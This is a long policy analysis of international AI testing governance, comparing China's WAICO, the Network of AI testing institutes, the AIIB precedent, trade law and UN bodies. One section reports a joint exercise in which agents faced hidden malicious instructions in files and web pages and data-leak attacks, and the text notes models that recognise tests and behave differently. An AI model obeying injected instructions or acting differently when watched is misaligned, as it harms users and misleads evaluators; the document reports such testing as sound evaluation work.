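Lipscy explains in *Renegotiating the World Order* that some fields offer more alternatives than others. Many kinds of donor can give development aid, so a country unhappy with the World Bank can credibly threaten to work with another donor. Crisis lending is harder to copy. The lender has to monitor financial institutions around the world, find large sums at short notice and take the blame for unpopular conditions, which favours a single institution, the International Monetary Fund (IMF). In the early 1980s Japan demanded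 more influence in both institutions and threatened to withhold money, and it got its way much faster at the World Bank. The comparison is useful because the two institutions have so much in common, and Lipscy also used it to test the theory in an article, *Explaining Institutional Change*.

Testing open-weight models resembles development aid in that anyone with skilled staff, enough computing power and free software such as Inspect can do it. A ministry that doubts a Network member's finding about a DeepSeek model can ask a university in São Paulo or a laboratory in Shanghai to check it, which gives the Network's testers a good reason to be careful and open. But WAICO would face the same competition. Because the Network's members can download Chinese open-weight models, Beijing can't bargain by withholding access to them.

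Testing a closed model before release is more like crisis lending because very few institutions can do it, in this case because it requires the developer's permission. An outside government that distrusts the British or American institute has no substitute for this work, and WAICO can't supply one. WAICO could therefore add to governments' choices mainly in the kinds of testing where they already have several options, and not in pre-release testing, where the Network's members have the greatest advantage.

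This could change if leading Chinese developers stopped giving their models away, which is possible given how little money they make from them. Chinese testers might then have early access to models that the Network couldn't examine. China could trade that access through WAICO or elsewhere.

For now, WAICO doesn't meet Morse and Keohane's definition of a challenger in testing, which requires a new body's rules to conflict with the old one's or significantly modify them. WAICO has no testing rules. Nor has anyone shown that China sought to join the Network or tried to change it from inside. But the agreement allows WAICO to align technical standards and governance rules, according to Magliveras, so a working group on testing would fit within its functions.

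Some states may create a rival institution mainly to be taken seriously. *Contested multilateralism as credible signaling* argues that taking on this burden shows how determined the dissatisfied states are, and can lead to a settlement with the older institution. By that measure, WAICO is not yet a strong signal about testing, because signing the agreement placed very little burden on most governments.

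### The bank that Washington opposed

The Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank (AIIB) is the closest precedent for a Chinese-led rival to a US-dominated institution. Washington publicly opposed the bank and pressed other countries not to join. Britain decided to join anyway in March 2015, and Germany, France, Italy, Australia and South Korea soon followed. The Western governments that joined argued that they could influence the bank from within. It opened in 2016 with 57 founding members, but the United States and Japan have never joined.

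In *The Impact of China's AIIB on the World Bank*, Qian, Vreeland and Zhao (2023) investigated whether the developing countries among these founders then turned away from the World Bank. They compiled data on 155 countries that took part in World Bank projects between 1992 and 2019, including 31 AIIB founders. They used a statistical model, based on trends before 2016 and patterns in the other countries, to estimate how many infrastructure projects the founders would have begun without the AIIB. Simply comparing how much each group changed could have been misleading, because founders and other countries had followed different trends before 2016.

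The founders began an average of 2.28 new World Bank infrastructure projects a year, about 0.66 fewer than the model predicted (95% credible interval 0.26 to 1.06). That is about 22% below the prediction. The gap was largest in 2017, and by 2019 the researchers could no longer distinguish it from zero.

The 22% figure comes from a model that adjusts for economic and political differences and includes only the 26 founders with complete data. Without those adjustments, and with all 31 founders included, the drop was a little over half as large, at 0.37 projects a year. Both versions point to a decline, but its size is uncertain. The researchers found no clear drop in the amount of money the World Bank committed to the founders.

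Even founders that had not yet borrowed from the AIIB began fewer World Bank infrastructure projects, so they weren't simply replacing one lender with another. Their World Bank projects in other fields, such as health and education, did not decline, and countries that joined the AIIB later showed no similar effect. Qian and colleagues concluded that the founders had chosen to deal less with the World Bank, whose procedures were slow and whose advice was intrusive. A World Bank project took more than two years on average to get from concept to first payment, while the AIIB took seven months from concept to approval.

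A World Bank specialist told the researchers that the bank "did try to win back more projects", much as Lipscy's theory would predict. The researchers found little sign that the United States had punished the founders as a group. But in a later paper, *In-Group Punishment in International Relations* (2024), they found that the American director at the World Bank was more likely to oppose or abstain on new projects for founders that were closer to the United States.

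The two banks have also cooperated. According to American University (2025), the AIIB had approved 306 projects worth $59 billion by February 2025 and had financed many of them jointly with other development banks, especially in its early years. In 2023 it agreed to guarantee up to $1 billion of World Bank loans. India is one of its largest borrowers, despite having poor relations with China.

### Loans and judgements

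WAICO has not repeated the AIIB's diplomatic success. Australia, France, Singapore, South Korea and the United Kingdom helped found the bank and now belong to the AI testing Network, but none had signed the WAICO agreement by the end of July, and neither had India. A testing body without these countries would lack some of the governments whose approval matters most to others.

More fundamentally, the comparison fails because testers offer judgements rather than loans. A government that borrows from two banks can build two bridges, but if two testers disagree about a model, it still has to work out which is right. The value of a test result also depends on how much people trust the tester, whereas a dollar is worth the same whoever lends it. China could become important in development finance by supplying capital, but it could not use capital to make a ministry in Brasília believe a test report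 from Shanghai.

The AIIB attracted borrowers partly by being quick and undemanding. A testing organisation that did the same would attract developers looking for an easy pass. Governments would soon learn to ignore its results, unless they mainly wanted a certificate to justify a purchase they had already decided to make.

The AIIB study offers one encouraging hint for WAICO, because some of the bank's founding members pulled back from the World Bank before they had received anything from the AIIB. The prospect of an alternative may therefore be enough to change how governments behave. WAICO's members might similarly feel freer to disregard the Network, though they can already do so because the Network's guidance is voluntary and it has no loans to withhold.

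### Influence without testing

Michael Caster of ARTICLE 19 warned that WAICO might not need to test anything to be influential. It could spread Chinese norms by training officials, promoting cheap Chinese models and organising votes at the UN.

Training is WAICO's most direct route to becoming a credible rival in testing. Officials who learn to assess AI on a Chinese course, with Chinese tools, will probably keep using them at work. Shinan Hao of Shanghai International Studies University expects AI cooperation to extend China's Belt and Road Initiative, according to Eco-Business' *China-led AI bloc could narrow digital divide, expand global influence*. Hao argues that developing countries' ties with China will deepen as they adopt Chinese models and technical standards, and that WAICO could join separate commercial projects into a more stable network. Hao also warns that this might increase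 pressure on developing countries to choose between rival systems.

The training on offer is small in scale so far. If all 5,000 places that Xi promised went to WAICO's other members, each country would get an average of about 27 a year. That is very few for Indonesia or Brazil, though it could be enough to train everyone in government who works on AI in a country the size of Dominica.

Xue Lan of Tsinghua University told Eco-Business that it was "a far-fetched fantasy" to see this help as a way of imposing Chinese values, and that China would welcome American participation. Xue is one of CnAISDA's leaders, so he isn't neutral. But Basu, who is much more critical of Beijing, also gives some reason to think the fear is overstated. China and Russia have promoted state control of the internet for a decade, but developing countries have not adopted their vision wholesale. Basu thinks governments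 such as India's and Indonesia's block online content mainly for domestic reasons.

Cheap Chinese models could spread Chinese norms more widely than courses could. Basu warns that a Chinese model might censor material on the right to protest wherever it is used. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can retrain it to remove such censorship, but a ministry without technical staff probably won't.

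WAICO can't take much credit for the spread of these models, though, because they had overtaken American ones on the OpenRouter marketplace before WAICO existed. Price and quality explain much of their spread. Alicia García Herrero points out in CEIAS's collection that systems such as Moonshot's Kimi K3 approach the quality of the best models at a fraction of Western prices.

Basu expected China to use WAICO to build agreement among its members and then coordinate their positions at the UN. The 38 signatories are a useful start, but they make up only about a fifth of the UN's 193 members, and Brazil or South Africa won't necessarily vote as China wishes. China and Zambia also lead a group of eighty countries and UN entities on building AI capacity, and in 2024 the General Assembly adopted a Chinese-sponsored resolution on AI by consensus. WAICO's advantage over the looser group would be a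 permanent secretariat. Magliveras thinks that if WAICO ever agreed on binding principles for AI, the UN would find it hard to leave the organisation out of its discussions.

### A container for existing projects?

Veronika Blablová's opposing view, that WAICO is mostly an "institutionalized container" for existing projects, fits the evidence better at present. China had already set up an AI centre for the BRICS countries in January 2025 and had another with Laos, and Basu expected WAICO to expand and consolidate such centres. Brazil's agreement with iFlytek also predated WAICO. Xinhua reported that when Guo Jiakun, a foreign ministry spokesman, described WAICO's priorities on 9 November, he mentioned practical cooperation and capacity-building for the Global South but not testing.

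Bringing these activities together in WAICO can still be useful to China. Small countries that once dealt with China one at a time would meet regularly in Shanghai, hear the same advice and perhaps buy compatible systems. Hao and Blablová mostly agree about what WAICO contains, but differ over how much a single organisation will add. Bilal Habib Qazi, an analyst in Islamabad, argues in Asia Times that the answer will depend on China's cooperation centres over the next five years, and that countries used to following rules written by others should accept an invitation to help write them.

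If WAICO influences testing in that time, it will most likely be through training. The Shanghai laboratory could teach officials from Laos or Zambia to run its tests, some of which use software written in London.

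## Does leaving China out split the technical standards for AI testing?

Testers in Shanghai already use British software, so some of the Network's methods have reached China without China joining. Standards could still split in three ways. Institutes in London and Shanghai could test the same Chinese model for different risks, such as cyberattacks in London and forbidden political content in Shanghai. They could test for the same risk with different methods. Or they could run almost the same test, but each government could refuse to accept the other's report.

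A split over risks does the least harm, because the ministry can learn something from each report. A split over methods is more confusing, because the ministry can't tell from conflicting results whether the model or the test is at fault. When one government refuses to recognise another's results, developers have to pay for the same test twice, even if the testers agree on the science. Better measurement can narrow differences in method, but recognition also depends on whether governments trust each other's testers.

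### Four possible outcomes

In *All Politics Is Global* (2007), the political scientist Daniel Drezner argues that the great powers, meaning the governments of the largest markets, mostly decide whether the world adopts common rules. The outcome depends on whether the great powers want the same rules and whether other states want them too.

| Outcome | Great powers | Other states | What it would look like in AI testing |
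|---|---|---|---|
| Harmonised standards | Agree | Agree | Regulators everywhere accept a good test report, whether it comes from London or Shanghai |
| Club standards | Agree | Object | Washington, Brussels and Beijing settle the methods and press everyone else to use them |
| Rival standards | Disagree | Side with one great power or another | Some countries demand tests by the Network's methods and others demand tests by Chinese ones |
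| Sham standards | Disagree | Object | Everyone signs a promise to test AI properly, and nobody enforces it |

Drezner's main example of club standards is international finance, including the bank rules that spread from the Basel Committee. His example of rival standards is genetically modified food, where the United States and the EU wanted different rules and each looked for supporters.

In 2007 Drezner counted only the United States and the EU as great powers. China's market now makes it one too, and because China is outside the Network, the Network isn't a club in Drezner's sense. If China joined and agreed on methods with the other two, the Network could become the club that critics think it already is. The risk of rival standards would fall, but smaller states would lose their alternative.

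For rival standards to emerge, the great powers must also want different tests. Conflicting results alone don't prove that they do, because testers with the same aims can also get different results, as the Network found when it tested its own methods.

### One exercise in nine languages

The Network's third joint testing exercise, its largest so far, dates from 17 July 2025, according to the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Advancing methods for agentic evaluations across domains* (2025). *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) lists participants from nine of the ten members and none from the United States, although the cyber tests used software from the American institute.

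The exercise tested AI agents, and Singapore led the half on fraud and leaks of sensitive information. In that half, two models, a larger closed one (agent A) and a smaller open-weight one (agent B), each attempted 156 tasks in every language. Members adapted most of the tasks from public test sets, but Kenya wrote ten new ones about fraud, including phishing and impersonation. Singapore's translators replaced the Kenyan payment service M-Pesa with Airtel Money for the Hindi version.

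The tasks covered three situations:

- The user asked for something harmful, and the agent passed only if it refused outright.
- The user asked for something harmless, but a file or web page contained a hidden malicious instruction. The agent passed if it didn't carry out the instruction.
- The user made a harmless request that could easily go wrong, such as emailing one of two people with the same name. The agent passed if it did the job safely or asked for clarification.

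An agent could fail a harmless task by refusing it or by being unable to use its tools, so the score reflects both caution and competence.

People who knew each language graded the results, and two other AI models judged them separately. The table shows how often the human graders passed each agent and how often each AI judge disagreed with them.

| Language | Graded by | Agent A passed | Agent B passed | Judge C disagreed | Judge D disagreed |
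|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | Singapore | 57% | 24% | 16% | 25% |
| Farsi | Canada | 47% | 21% | 22% | 27% |
| French | France | 51% | 35% | 15% | 24% |
| Hindi | Singapore | 48% | 26% | 26% | 48% |
| Japanese | Japan | 52% | 25% | not given | not given |
| Kiswahili | Kenya | 51% | 20% | 38% | 42% |
| Korean | South Korea | 40% | 20% | 17% | 22% |
| Mandarin | Australia | 39% | 27% | 43% | 55% |
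| Telugu | Canada | about 33% | about 14% | 35–40% | 35–40% |

Some of these figures are approximate. The Japanese and Mandarin pass rates combine results for separate groups of tasks, and the disagreement rates for English, French, Hindi, Korean and Mandarin average the fraud and leakage results. Each agent also attempted each task only once, so small differences mean little.

Agent A did better than agent B in every language. Agent A was safest in English, but agent B did better in French, Hindi and Mandarin than in English. A low score in a less common language did not always mean that an agent was more dangerous. The Canadian team found that the agents often began a harmful task in Farsi but failed to finish it because they couldn't use the tools. The team expected the agents to become less safe in Farsi as they became more capable.

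Judge C disagreed with the human graders in about 23% of cases on average and judge D in about 28%, according to UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise*. In most languages the judges were more lenient than the human graders, but in Mandarin they were stricter. Judge D was the smaller model, and its developer claimed support only for English. A testing body with little money would probably have to use a judge like D.

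The Network's members didn't always count disagreement the same way, either. Seah and colleagues give maximum disagreement rates of 36% for judge C and 41% for judge D, but the Australian figures for Mandarin are well above both. One likely reason is that the main analysis left out responses the human graders couldn't score, while the Australian team mentioned them as a partial cause of its high rates.

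The biggest differences between languages came from 13 fraud tasks with hidden malicious instructions. By the human graders' count, agent A passed four in English, three in Japanese, one in Mandarin and all 13 in Kiswahili. Kenyans graded the Kiswahili results and Australians the Mandarin ones, so part of the gap could come from differences between the graders rather than the agent's behavior.

### Two honest testers, two verdicts

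The choice of grader alone can make a large difference to an agent's test results. The Japanese team's figures include 25 English-language tasks in which a hidden instruction was meant to make the agent leak private data. Human graders passed one agent on 21 of these tasks (84%), while a judge model passed the same agent on seven (28%).

Suppose the ministry in Brasília accepts any agent that passes at least 70% of such tasks. The London institute uses human graders and reports that the agent is acceptable. The Shanghai institute uses the judge model and reports that it is unsafe. Both institutes reported their results honestly, and the small number of tasks doesn't explain the gap, because both graded the same 25 attempts. But a minister who already expects the institutes to disagree for political reasons would probably see the reports as proof that they do.

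The choice of grader can even change which of two agents looks better. On 25 harmless English tasks with no hidden attack, human graders passed the first agent on 68% and the second on 28%. The judge model passed them on 68% and 72%, which put the second agent slightly ahead.

The ministry could find the cause if both institutes published their grading instructions and full records of what the agent did. The French team noticed that the judges had to work out what kind of task they were grading, although the testers already knew, so it wrote simpler instructions that left out this step. Testers in rival countries could make the same kind of correction without belonging to the same group if they let each other see their instructions and records.

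Method mattered less in the other half of the exercise, in which Britain, Australia and the EU's AI Office gave two open-weight models hacking problems and varied the settings. Removing a tool, rewording the prompt or doubling the amount of text a model could produce made little difference to its success. The choice of problem set mattered most. Randomness in the answers affected one of the models, but Seah and colleagues name a different model in their results than in their conclusions.

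### What the two sides' documents require

The Network (NAAIMES) addresses some of these problems in its July 2026 guidance, *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models*. Under the guidance, evaluators should check automated judges against people and score every model in the same way, though they may vary the prompts to get the best out of each one. They should also record which company hosted the model, because the same model can perform differently on another company's computers.

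The guidance builds on NIST AI 800-2, a draft on automated testing from the American standards agency that houses CAISI. It takes from the draft the principles that results should be comparable, tests should resemble real use, and costs should be controlled. It also advises evaluators to keep the questions they use to adjust a test separate from those they use for the final score, and suggests starting with 70–80% for adjustment and 20–30% for the final score. The other nine members started from an American draft, though nothing in this advice is specific to the United States.

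China's main standard for generative AI, by contrast, specifies what to test for and what counts as a pass. The cybersecurity standards committee TC260 set out the requirements in February 2024, and a national standard based on them took effect in November 2025. The 2024 document lists 31 risks, including content that violates "core socialist values", discrimination, and infringement of people's rights. A developer needs a bank of at least 2,000 test questions. In a sample of at least 1,000 answers, at least 90% have to be acceptable. The model also has to refuse at least 95% of the questions it should refuse and no more than 5% of those it should answer.

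The Network's guidance and the Chinese standard barely overlap, so they hardly contradict each other. A tester could apply the Network's statistical advice to the Chinese question bank. Like the Network's exercise, the Chinese standard penalises a model that refuses too much. The Network's guidance doesn't set a pass mark or cover tests of agents or attempts to break through a model's safeguards.

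American and Chinese tests conflict mainly over political content. CAISI gives Chinese models a "CCP alignment score", which measures how often their answers agree with Communist Party talking points, and treats a high score as evidence of censorship. An answer that repeats the Party's position on Taiwan would help a model in a Chinese assessment and count against it in the American one. Better measurement can't resolve this conflict, because the two sides disagree about what the test is for.

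China's absence from the Network didn't cause this conflict. Chinese law required developers to follow socialist values before the Network existed, and giving China a seat wouldn't change that law. CAISI developed its own censorship test, which isn't part of the Network's guidance.

Chinese work on frontier risks is much closer to the Network members' interests. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (July 2025) applied the framework of the Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI, and included biological and chemical tests that Concordia ran. The February 2026 edition covers cyberattacks, persuasion, deception, AI research without human control, and models that copy themselves. British and American testers worry about most of these risks too.

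The Shanghai framework also covers how to interpret results, which the Network's guidance does not. It sets yellow lines, where developers should strengthen their safeguards, and red lines, where they should stop developing or releasing the model. Testers who agree on every measurement could still disagree about where to draw such lines.

China has no single way of testing frontier models that could serve as the rival standard. *ForesightSafety Bench* (Tong, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) is another set of tests, from the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance and the Chinese Academy of Sciences. Concordia runs its own monitoring platform. In November 2026, it and the Chinese developer Z.AI also published the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026).

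### American and Chinese tests of Chinese models

The choice of tests can change how far behind a Chinese model appears to be, as DeepSeek's V4 Pro shows. DeepSeek's own results put the model roughly level with American models about two months old. CAISI (2026) tested it in April and concluded that it was about eight months behind the leading American models.

CAISI scores models much as an exam scores students. If a model has ability θ and a question has difficulty δ, the chance of a correct answer is 1 / (1 + e^(δ − θ)). CAISI estimates the abilities and difficulties that best fit all the results, then converts ability to a scale on which every extra 200 points triples the odds of solving a task. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1260 and V4 Pro scored 800, so the American model's odds of solving any given task were about 12 times as high.

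That gap depends heavily on which tests go into the average. V4 Pro nearly matched GPT-5.5 on well-known public tests of science and mathematics, scoring 90% to GPT-5.5's 96% on one and 97% to 100% on another. But it scored 44% to GPT-5.5's 78% on a programming test that CAISI built and kept private, and 46% to 79% on a partly private test of abstract reasoning.

CAISI has a good defence of its choice. It committed to its tests before seeing the results, and the Network recommends private questions. CAISI also reproduced one of DeepSeek's own scores to check that it was running the model properly. But outsiders can't repeat a private test, so anyone who distrusts CAISI has to take its word on one of the tests that contributed most to the bad result. CAISI could reduce this problem by letting a trusted third party, such as the Singaporean institute, inspect the questions.

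American and Chinese testers have also examined the same model, Kimi K2 Thinking, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. CAISI published results on the model's capabilities and political censorship in December 2025. Two months later *DeepSight* (2026), a Chinese testing toolkit, scored 14 models for safety on nine frontier risks and put Kimi K2 Thinking first with 74.9 out of 100, just ahead of OpenAI's GPT-4o at 73.6 and GPT-5.2 at 73.1.

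These findings are compatible, because a model can be safe by one measure and censored by another. But the toolkit's ranking is sensitive to how the results are weighted. The overall score is a plain average of nine results, and Kimi's ranged from about 1 to 98. Kimi had the worst manipulation score of all 14 models, so giving manipulation more weight could easily have put another model first.

Neither side's tests always favour its own country's models. On the Chinese side, *DeepSight* gave the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 the lowest score on a test of knowledge relevant to weapons of mass destruction. On the American side, CAISI's first evaluation of DeepSeek models found them behind American ones on performance, cost, security and adoption. In 2026, however, it reported that DeepSeek's V4 Pro was cheaper to use than a comparable American model on five of seven tests.

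The British and American institutes jointly tested a newer Kimi model in July 2026. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that the model completed an average of 17 steps in a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, compared with 28.5 for the best American models. Kimi finished the whole attack in one of ten attempts, and its safeguards did not stop it from trying. The testers had switched off the American models' outer safeguards to measure what those models could do, so the results don't show how the public versions would compare with Kimi on refusing to help.

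Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China* reported in August that its risk measures had risen severalfold as several models crossed an important threshold. In late October it reported that Kimi had curbed cyber offence. It is unclear whether the British and American finding contributed to this. But the episode suggests that testers on both sides worried about the same danger, and that a Chinese developer was prepared to act on it.

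### Where the methods are converging

The clearest sign of convergence is that Chinese testers use Inspect, the British institute's software, because a shared tool makes it easier to repeat someone else's test. CAISI also used Inspect when it tested V4 Pro as an agent. But two testers who both use Inspect can still choose different questions, graders and pass marks.

Concordia's monitoring platform covers cyberattacks, biological risks, chemical risks and loss of control in models from 15 developers. *10 key insights from the frontier ai risk monitoring* describes it as the first platform in China to focus on catastrophic risks. The platform tracks models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google alongside DeepSeek's, so readers can compare Chinese and American models using the same method.

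Experts from both sides have also worked on a shared text, Singapore AISI's *Singapore Consensus 2026* (2026), a report on AI safety research. Its steering committee includes Xue Lan, Andrew Yao and Brian Tse of Concordia AI, as well as Lee Wan Sie, a Singaporean official who contributed to the Network's joint exercise. They serve as individuals and can't commit their governments, but Lee can discuss the Network's methods with Chinese colleagues.

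Countries cooperate formally on AI standards through the joint AI committee of ISO and IEC. China is a full participant and hosted the committee's first meeting in Beijing in 2018. It has also adopted ISO/IEC 42001, the committee's standard for managing AI within an organisation, as a national standard. That standard doesn't cover how to test a frontier model, but the committee is developing a series of standards on testing AI.

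The practices that the American institute, CAISI, helped the Network write are mostly ordinary measurement science that a Chinese laboratory could use. But CAISI's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026) says that the institute takes part in order to promote technical practices that "reflect American values, and counter authoritarian influence". This description gives Beijing a reason to reject the practices.

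In Drezner's terms, testing for dangerous abilities is moving towards harmonised practice, though without an agreed standard. Tests of political content already follow rival rules, and probably would even if China belonged to the Network. China's absence doesn't appear to have caused a general split in methods, since much of the convergence in testing for dangerous abilities happened while China was outside.

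China's absence could matter more for the Network's planned guidance on agents, which were much harder to test than chatbots in its joint exercise. Chinese institutions can read the guidance once it is published, but they won't take part in the joint exercises behind it. If they settle on different ways of grading agents in the meantime, both sides will have staff, software and past results that make their methods hard to change.

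A seat for China in the Network would help most with getting China and other members to recognise each other's test reports. Members that have graded the same results together have some reason to trust each other's reports, and Chinese testers lack that experience with most members. In the joint exercise, Australians graded the Mandarin results, and nobody from a Chinese institute could object if they misread an answer. The Network doesn't certify models, so members have had little to recognise so far.

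That could change through regulation. The Network's guidance notes that the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI already requires evaluations to be valid and reproducible. These requirements concern the quality of an evaluation rather than its country of origin. If a regulator used the Network's guidance to interpret them, trade law might apply.

### Trade law and invitation-only bodies

The World Trade Organization's Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade requires governments to base their mandatory technical rules on relevant international standards where these exist, unless a standard would be ineffective or inappropriate for the rule's purpose. If a rule follows such a standard and serves a legitimate aim such as safety, the WTO presumes that it isn't an unnecessary obstacle to trade. A similar duty covers the procedures governments use to check whether products comply.

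A standard can gain this advantage only if it comes from a body open to at least all WTO members, so a group of countries can't gain it just by calling its document international. The WTO's Appellate Body applied that openness test in *US–Tuna II* (2012), a dispute over tuna labels.

Mexico had complained that American conditions for labelling tuna "dolphin-safe" should have used the definition from an international dolphin conservation agreement. But a new country could join that agreement only if the existing parties invited it by consensus. The Appellate Body ruled that the agreement therefore wasn't open to all WTO members, so its definition wasn't an international standard. The ruling overturned an earlier panel's finding and favoured the United States.

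The Network would very probably fail the same test, because it has no published route for others to join. The EU or Japan could still write the Network's methods into law, but they couldn't rely on the presumption that protects rules based on international standards. A country that ignored the methods would not breach its duty to use international standards. WAICO is open to any state, which would help it pass the test, but it would also need recognised activities in standardisation and has none yet.

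If the ISO/IEC committee published a suitable standard for testing AI models, governments would be expected to start from it. China could then complain if the EU imposed the Network's methods on Chinese developers instead, and the US could complain if China ignored the standard.

This argument applies to only part of AI testing, however, because the agreement covers goods, and WTO members have never settled whether software sold over the internet is a good or a service. An AI model inside a medical device or a car would be easier to bring under the agreement than a chatbot on a website. The WTO's agreement on services also refers to standards from bodies open to all members, but mainly as something to take into account when judging whether a government has kept its commitments.

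The duty to use international standards applies most strongly to mandatory rules, whereas the Network's document is only advice to evaluators. The agreement also exempts what governments require when they buy for their own use. A European public health service could therefore demand tests by the Network's methods without breaching the agreement, although a separate one on government purchasing might apply. A private hospital would have even more freedom. These buyers may well do more than regulators to spread the Network's methods.

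Enforcement is weak too. The WTO's Appellate Body has been unable to hear appeals since December 2019 because the United States blocked the appointment of new members. A government that loses a case can therefore usually keep the ruling from taking legal effect by appealing it, unless the parties have agreed to another way of settling appeals.

Trade law is therefore unlikely to stop the Network's methods from spreading. It mainly gives the members a reason to take their best methods to the ISO/IEC committee, where China has a vote. That process is slow, but advice on checking automated judges or keeping proper records should stay useful longer than any particular test. China could also follow such advice without accepting anyone else's politics.

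## Can United Nations bodies supply the missing legitimacy?

The UN is the only one of the three forums that includes the United States, China and nearly every country outside the Network. Since 2024 it has created a scientific panel on AI and an annual meeting on AI governance. Both give outsiders a voice they lack in the Network, but neither is responsible for testing models.

### From a promise to a panel

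When UN members adopted the Global Digital Compact in September 2024, they promised to set up the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (the Panel) and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance (the Dialogue). They took another 11 months to agree on the details. The UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), a resolution adopted without a vote on 26 August 2025, created both bodies.

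The Secretary-General, António Guterres, had to hold an open call and recommend 40 experts, balanced by region and sex. No more than two could share a nationality or an employer, and all had to disclose conflicts of interest. Guterres chose from more than 2,600 candidates, according to Digital Watch's *UN General Assembly appoints experts to the Independent International Scientific Panel*.

The Assembly usually approves such lists without dispute, but on 12 February 2026 the United States asked for a recorded vote. The United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members* gives the result as 117 in favour and two against (the United States and Paraguay). Tunisia and Ukraine abstained, and the other 72 members didn't vote. China, Russia and American allies in Europe and Asia all voted in favour, Newsday reported. None of the Network's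 other eight countries voted against or abstained.

The Panel has two Chinese members, Haitao Song and Jian Wang, and two American members, Vipin Kumar and Martha Palmer. Its co-chairs are Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist, and Maria Ressa, a journalist from the Philippines. About half of its 40 members come from developing countries, including India, Brazil, South Africa and Nigeria. Every country in the Network except Kenya has at least one national on the Panel.

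All of them serve as individuals. Song and Wang can discuss testing with British and American colleagues, but they can't commit Beijing to anything.

### What the two bodies may do

The resolution gives neither body the power to test a model or commission a test. The Panel's job is "synthesizing and analysing existing research", which it does in one summary report a year and in shorter briefs on subjects it chooses. A new test of a DeepSeek model would be new research. The Panel may set up working groups and consult outside experts informally, but these powers do not extend to hiring an evaluator.

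The Panel could, however, review test methods. Studies of how well tests work are existing research, so it could publish a brief comparing the Network's guidance with the Shanghai laboratory's methods. This might help a ministry understand why London and Shanghai had reached different verdicts on the same model. The Panel couldn't officially approve either method, because its reports must be "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive", and it has no right to see private test questions or unpublished results.

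The resolution also limits both bodies to non-military uses of AI. This boundary is awkward for AI testing because the same test of hacking ability can measure how much a model would help a criminal gang or an army. The Panel has already left out the military aspects of chemical and biological misuse.

The Dialogue is an annual meeting of up to two days for governments, companies, researchers and campaigners. They may share good practice and discuss subjects such as safe AI systems and the compatibility of different countries' approaches. Testing would fit under either subject. But the Dialogue takes no decisions. Its two co-chairs, one from a developed and one from a developing country, summarise the discussion in writing.

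Governments will have one chance to agree on something more. The co-chairs of the second Dialogue, due in New York in May 2027, must hold consultations among governments on "common understandings on priority areas" for governing AI. The results will feed into a review of the Global Digital Compact during the Assembly session that opens in September 2027. At that review, the Assembly may also decide whether to continue the Panel and the Dialogue.

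The UN body whose work is closest to AI testing is the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), which writes technical standards for telecommunications. One of its study groups works on AI benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions. ITU standards are voluntary unless governments write them into law. The ITU could therefore publish a method for testing models, but others would have to run the tests and act on the results.

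### The Panel's first report

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI first met in March 2026 and published a preliminary report on 1 July. Its first comprehensive report is due in 2027, according to a United Nations (2026) press release. The Panel (2026) found that AI was improving faster than anyone's ability to measure it. Companies largely design the safety tests for their own models, and governments mostly see the data developers choose to share. A model may have memorised the answers to a public test during training, or may recognise that it is being tested and behave differently. Most countries, including many rich ones, lack the expertise to assess a frontier model.

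The Network's members had left open how to test a whole AI system. The Panel went further on this point, concluding that evaluators must test the system as people actually use it, including its tools, surroundings and users. This is sensible advice, but the Panel didn't explain how to follow it, and the Network's joint exercise on agents suggests that doing so is difficult.

The Panel mentioned the Network only in passing, under its old name, in a list of existing forums that also included the AI summits, China's World AI Conference and the ISO/IEC committee. It described each of them as "thematic, partial and ad hoc". It thought a permanent UN platform for talks between developers, governments and scientists was one promising option, as a complement to the others. A UN panel has an interest in favouring a UN platform, but its description of the Network is fair.

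The report contains little evidence on testing that was new to specialists. The Panel cites the International AI Safety Report for several of its main points about testing. The British government launched that survey after Bletchley, and Bengio is its lead author too. The findings may still be right, but so far the UN has mostly added a fairer way of choosing who presents the evidence, which is useful to a government that would hesitate to cite a British document.

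### Two days in Geneva

The Dialogue held its first full session in Geneva on 6 and 7 July. All 193 UN members could attend, and 163 sent delegations, as did more than 1,000 other organisations, according to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published*. In *Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2026), the European Union welcomed it as the first UN meeting of all members on AI governance.

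The organisers had collected more than 1,500 written submissions beforehand. Governments were the only group to rank capacity-building first, while most other groups put safety first, according to *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*, a Brookings Institution briefing by Tanner, Kerry and colleagues (2026). This ranking is some of the best available evidence of what governments want from AI diplomacy, and it fits what Brazil, India and Kenya have asked for elsewhere.

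The co-chairs, from El Salvador and Estonia, found four areas of emerging agreement, none of them about testing. UN ODET's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* lists them as AI's promise for development, the gaps in countries' capacity, human rights (especially children's), and the need for international cooperation.

Testing did come up in the discussions. According to a United Nations transcript, Costa Rica proposed that countries work before the 2027 session on methods for evaluating AI in many languages and on "pathways towards mutual recognition of testing, auditing, and certification". Urvashi Aneja, who directs a research studio in Goa, told the meeting that the lack of oversight capacity was one of the least-discussed divides in AI. The ITU recorded a call to help developing countries with evaluations.

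China made a more concrete move that week at the ITU's summit, which overlapped with the Dialogue. CAICT, the think tank inside China's industry ministry, launched an initiative there that invites organisations around the world to pool their benchmarks and their ability to test models. Tanner and colleagues mention it only briefly, and it is too early to know who will join. But the initiative went further on testing than anything in the published summaries of WAICO's agreement, signed the following week. China may find it easier to recruit testing partners at a UN event, where the initiative looks technical, than through an organisation it hosts.

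### Washington says no

In March 2024 the United States sponsored the General Assembly's first resolution on AI, which called for safe and trustworthy systems and passed by consensus. The Trump administration reversed this support for UN work on AI. It spoke against the UN's plans at the Security Council in September 2025, the day before the Dialogue's launch, according to CSIS's *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals*. During the February vote, the American representative called the Panel and the Dialogue "a significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence".

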